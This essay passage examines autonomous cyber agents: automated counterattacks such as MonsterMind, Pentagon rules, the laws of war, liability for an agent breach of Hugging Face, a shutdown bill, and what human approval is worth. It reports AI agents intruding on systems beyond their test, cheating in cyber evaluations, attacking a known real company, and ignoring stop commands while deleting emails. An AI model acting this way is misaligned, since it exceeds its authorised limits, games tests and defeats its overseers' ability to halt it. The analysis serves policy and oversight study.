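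Firing back also requires far more certainty than blocking. Once the software has blocked an attack, the only benefit of a counterattack is preventing further ones. If those would cost $50,000, and disabling a hospital's systems by mistake would cost $10 million, then under the rule for isolating machines, the software should fire only when the chance of having the right culprit is above 99.5%. Investigators rarely reach that certainty in weeks, let alone seconds. A congressional subcommittee concluded in 2010 that tracing every interaction on a network was "impractical and quite likely unconstitutional". Snowden raised a related privacy objection, that the NSA would have needed access to virtually all private communications entering the country.

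### Two automatic systems

Suppose two countries run such systems, and one system wrongly attributes a criminal's attack to the other country and retaliates. The second country's system detects that retaliation, which is a real attack, and strikes back. Neither system makes a detection error after that, and each new attack seems to confirm the original misattribution.

The exchange dies out if each reply is weaker than the attack it answers. If each reply is half as strong, the seventh is less than 1% as strong as the first attack. If each is one and a half times as strong, the 17th is nearly a thousand times as strong as the first attack, and at ten seconds per reply, the two systems reach it in under three minutes. In practice they would run out of targets or tools much sooner, but an officer who needs ten minutes to work out what is happening would still be too late. Limiting each system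 to one automatic reply would stop the exchange, with little loss of protection if the systems keep blocking attacks.

Popular Science's *Edward Snowden Reveals NSA's MonsterMind Program* compared MonsterMind to the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which fails as a deterrent partly because the Americans don't know it exists. Any secret system of retaliation has the same flaw, since it can't deter attackers who don't know about it but can still start a conflict. The magazine thought the stakes were much lower than in the film because most cyberattacks were thefts of data. That was fair in 2014. Three years later, NotPetya did far less damage than a nuclear war would, but the damage was of a different kind from data theft.

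### The Pentagon's directive and its exception

The United States' policy on weapons that choose their own targets doesn't cover cyber operations. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A weapon may select and attack targets without a person approving each shot, provided it keeps to the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. Three senior officials must approve most fully autonomous weapons before formal development, and again before the forces receive them.

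The directive excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", along with mines and unarmed vehicles, without giving a reason.

Removing the exclusion might change less than expected, because the directive does not require senior review for weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. Many attacks on computers would arguably qualify. The duty to stop or ask would make more difference, since it is meant to prevent an agent that loses its target from searching elsewhere.

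In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the exclusion. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of June 5 required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by September 3) and to review it every year. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* called for tighter definitions. The 2023 text therefore applied for at least the first seven months of 2026.

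The argument over the update has mostly concerned physical weapons. Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary that a hurried revision could shorten testing and limit human judgment. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes how a Senate committee tried to write human judgment and responsibility into law while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. CSIS wants the software that selects targets to count as a weapon in its own right. If the Pentagon accepted that for drones, it would find it harder to explain why software that attacks computers should stay outside the directive.

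Allied governments have no more precise standard. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". These phrases don't make clear whether a person who approves an operation in the morning has exercised enough judgment over what an agent does in the afternoon.

### The separate rule for cyber weapons

The Pentagon has a rule for testing cyber weapons, the Department of War's *Test and Evaluation of Cyberspace Effects and Enabling Capabilities* (2026), which took effect on July 15. It covers any code that uses decision logic to cause an attack effect, and explicitly includes AI. Testers have to consider collateral damage, reliability, misuse and whether an enemy could take over the weapon. Before they finish the test plan, they must assess how the weapon might interact with critical infrastructure and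 nuclear systems.

The instruction governs what the Pentagon must learn about a weapon before using it. Its policy and procedures do not require a person to approve the weapon's actions. The instruction lists "attribution" among the things to test, but uses the word to mean how easily somebody could trace the weapon to its source, which is nearly the opposite of Snowden's worry.

The instruction also excludes unmodified, publicly available software. The spies who used Claude in 2025 relied mostly on free tools, and a military unit that did the same might need to test only the code it wrote to connect them. In an emergency, commanders may waive some of the tests but not all, and the units must still complete and document the ones they skipped. The head of US Cyber Command must grant the waiver for an operation under that command's authority, and that waiver can last indefinitely.

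Testing works best for weapons that behave in use as they did in the test, but an adaptable agent may encounter a network unlike any used in testing. Under the instruction, developers must report changes in the weapon or the target environment so that officials can decide whether to retest. There is no time for a retest when an agent changes its plan during an operation.

### What the law of armed conflict requires

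The law of war applies to cyber operations in an armed conflict, even those the Pentagon's directive excludes. Three of the law's rules matter most here.

| Rule | What the attacker must do | How an agent's choices strain it |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Attack only combatants and military objectives | The agent picks the next machine, which may belong to civilians |
| Proportionality | Refrain if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage | The agent may not know what the operation is worth, and the commander doesn't know the route |
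| Precautions | Verify targets, choose less harmful means, and call off the attack if the facts change | Somebody has to repeat the check at every step, at the agent's speed |

A commander can satisfy the rule of distinction for the first target by approving it personally. After that, the agent's easiest way in may be through a cloud server that both soldiers and shops use. Proportionality is similarly difficult, because the commander must know roughly how many machines the agent will touch to account for the combined risk to civilians. If an agent disables ten machines on its way and each has a 5% chance of supporting an essential civilian service, there is a 40% chance that at least one does.

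The duty to take precautions is probably the hardest for an autonomous agent to meet, because it continues after launch. An attacker must stop once it becomes apparent that a target is civilian, and Claude's mistaken attacks during tests show that a model can identify its target as a real company and still continue. Unlike a missile, though, an agent can read the files on a machine before disabling it. A military that programmed an agent to make that check, and to stop when in doubt, might take better precautions than one that used a worm.

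Lawyers also disagree about whether disabling a computer without physically damaging it is an "attack". If it isn't, the proportionality rule doesn't apply. MonsterMind would mostly have operated in peacetime, when a state may take countermeasures only against the state that wronged it. A government that retaliates against the wrong country breaks the law, even if a software error caused the mistake.

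### Civilians who configure an agent and leave it running

The law of war also raises the question of when a civilian who joins in a cyberattack loses protection. Soldiers may target a civilian only "for such time as" that person is directly involved in the fighting. The question is a practical one, since hundreds of thousands of people subscribed to the channel of Ukraine's volunteer IT Army in 2022.

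Saito, Godsoe and Tan (2026), in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, examine one part of the International Committee of the Red Cross's 2009 test for whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities. This part requires a direct causal link between the civilian's act and the harm. The act must either cause the harm in one causal step or be an integral part of a concrete and coordinated operation that does. A lookout at an ambush takes a direct part, but someone who finances weapons does not, even if the attack could not have happened without the money.

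A volunteer who uses a language model to write an attack script and then launches it fits the first description, and so does one who approves each step an agent proposes. But if a volunteer gives a group of agents a broad goal and leaves, the agents make the decisions that lead to the harm. Saito and colleagues argue that the volunteer's act is then more than one causal step from the harm, and that it isn't part of a coordinated operation, because no other people are carrying one out. On this argument, the test puts the volunteer in the same category as a weapons researcher, so a civilian would gain protection by delegating more.

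One objection is that a mine also acts after its user has left, and the Red Cross guidance treats laying one as direct participation. Saito and colleagues reply that whoever lays a mine has already fixed the decisions it will carry out. This reply works when the volunteer gives the agent a vague goal, such as disrupting the enemy's supplies. It is less convincing when the volunteer names one military server and leaves only the method to the agent, which looks much like launching a missile that steers itself. Saito and colleagues accept that such differences matter and propose classifying operations on a five-level scale by how much the person fixed at the start. They find that existing technical instruments for governing AI don't record this.

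The phrase "for such time as" is also unclear. If an agent runs for three weeks, the volunteer might be a lawful target only during the few minutes of typing, or for the whole three weeks, even while asleep. Because the answer determines whether soldiers may kill someone, there is good reason not to widen the category just to close the gap. A volunteer who is protected from attack can still be prosecuted.

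### Intent, negligence and the California suit

Outside war, courts ask who committed a crime and who should pay. Happe and colleagues argue that agents spread responsibility among the people who run them, the makers of the tools, the makers of the models and others. Assigning it is harder in some cases than in others. The hacker who used Cairn against more than a thousand websites wanted the break-ins, and the agents' choice of route hardly excuses him. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had made the models, run the test and reduced the safeguards. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, concludes that whoever removes known safety measures "owns what happens next".

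That is a sensible moral rule, but American computer crime law applies a narrower test. The main offences in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act require that a person knowingly or intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. OpenAI's staff intended to run a test. The agents identified Hugging Face as outside their task, but the law doesn't treat software as a person capable of criminal intent, and a company's guilt normally depends on what its employees did and knew.

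A prosecutor could point out that after the alert of June 27, staff knew that agents were reaching other systems and let the test continue. This is evidence of carelessness, perhaps recklessness. One offence in the act covers reckless damage, but only if the access itself was intentional. The act therefore applies much more easily to a criminal who delegates everything to agents than to a company that loses control of them.

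California sued OpenAI in 2026 over its agents' intrusions. A civil case is easier to prove than a criminal one, because the plaintiff only has to show that its version is more likely than not. Some civil claims, such as negligence, also need no proof that anybody intended a break-in. In a negligence case, the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care. Under one well-known American test, a defendant is negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the chance of that harm. With the hypothetical costs used earlier, OpenAI was negligent under this test in not pausing its agents if the chance of a break-in was above 1%.

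Victims have trouble recovering their losses. Courts often refuse damages for negligence when the loss is purely financial, and most of the cost of rebuilding servers falls into that category. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue, but it expressly excludes claims for negligent software design.

A state can seek penalties even when it was not the victim. California's attorney general, for example, can use the state's unfair-competition law, which allows up to $2,500 per violation but does not define a violation. Nobody had to settle how to count violations when a person broke into one computer at a time, but the count matters more when many agents attack at once. If a court applied the law to the Hugging Face breach, the maximum penalty would be about $100,000 counting each of the 41 servers, $1.75 million counting each of the roughly 700 agents, or more than $42 million counting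 each of the 17,000 logged events.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the breach, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. The bill would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. They would also have to report events such as ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage, or a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down.

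The bill cites the Hugging Face breach, but its reporting duty would probably not have covered it. Developers need to report only what happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. The sponsors' draft is dated July 13, before either company had said anything in public, which may explain the mismatch. The exemption would cover many cases. AISI found that all five leading models it examined tried to cheat in its cyber tests, in 8 to 14% of runs, and about half of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs involved attacking a system other than the intended one. It makes sense to exempt harmless cheating inside a closed test, but not an intrusion into a stranger's servers just because it began in a test.

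A shutdown power helps only if somebody knows when to use it. OpenAI already had the power to stop its own test, but for weeks it didn't realise that it should. A shutdown power also can't stop criminals who run open models on their own computers. An order to shut down a widely used model would switch off every defensive agent that depends on it, so the secretary would need a way to exempt them.

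The bill is still a proposal. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### What a person's approval is worth

Requiring human approval has advantages even if people are no better judges than machines. It limits how fast an error can repeat, and it would interrupt the exchange between two automatic systems. It also leaves a named person who knew what the agent was about to do, and a court looking for intent would otherwise lack such a person.

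But the person approving an action has to be able to understand the request. An officer who must approve 1,000 actions in an eight-hour shift has about 29 seconds for each. If ten are wrong and the officer catches two, the other eight go ahead, and the officer's signature makes them look carefully reviewed. At that pace, the approver may be there mainly to take the blame. Happe and colleagues add that even interactive tools hide many steps behind one request, so users approve work they haven't inspected. They infer from software companies' growing investment in AI that businesses prefer full autonomy and will give up human approval.

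They also call human approval "a safety measure, not a security one". It helps well-meaning operators avoid accidents, but a criminal will approve an attack on anyone. People also cause accidents without AI agents. Snowden told Wired that NSA hackers tried to plant spying software in a Syrian router in 2012, but broke the router and cut Syria off from the internet. He had heard this from an intelligence officer, and several of Schneier's readers doubted that one router could do so much.

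Letting the agent run while a person watches is not a safe substitute either. Saito and colleagues describe a case in which a user told an agent only to suggest emails for deletion. The agent lost that restriction when it condensed its notes. It then began deleting emails and ignored repeated commands to stop until the user physically shut it down.

It is better to require approval only for the decisions that matter most. The same officer could then spend 24 minutes on each of 20 actions. Those should include attacking any system outside the operator's own network, moving to a target nobody has named, and anything that staff can't undo. Under this rule, MonsterMind could block an incoming attack without asking, because a mistaken block is usually easy to lift, but it would need a person's approval to fire back. Firing back can wait because the block gives that person time to find out whose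 computer is at the other end.

Responsibility should follow the same division, so whoever approves a counterattack should answer for it. For everything the agent does without asking, it makes more sense for responsibility to rest with the people who set its limits and could have stopped it than with an employee who clicked "approve" every 29 seconds.
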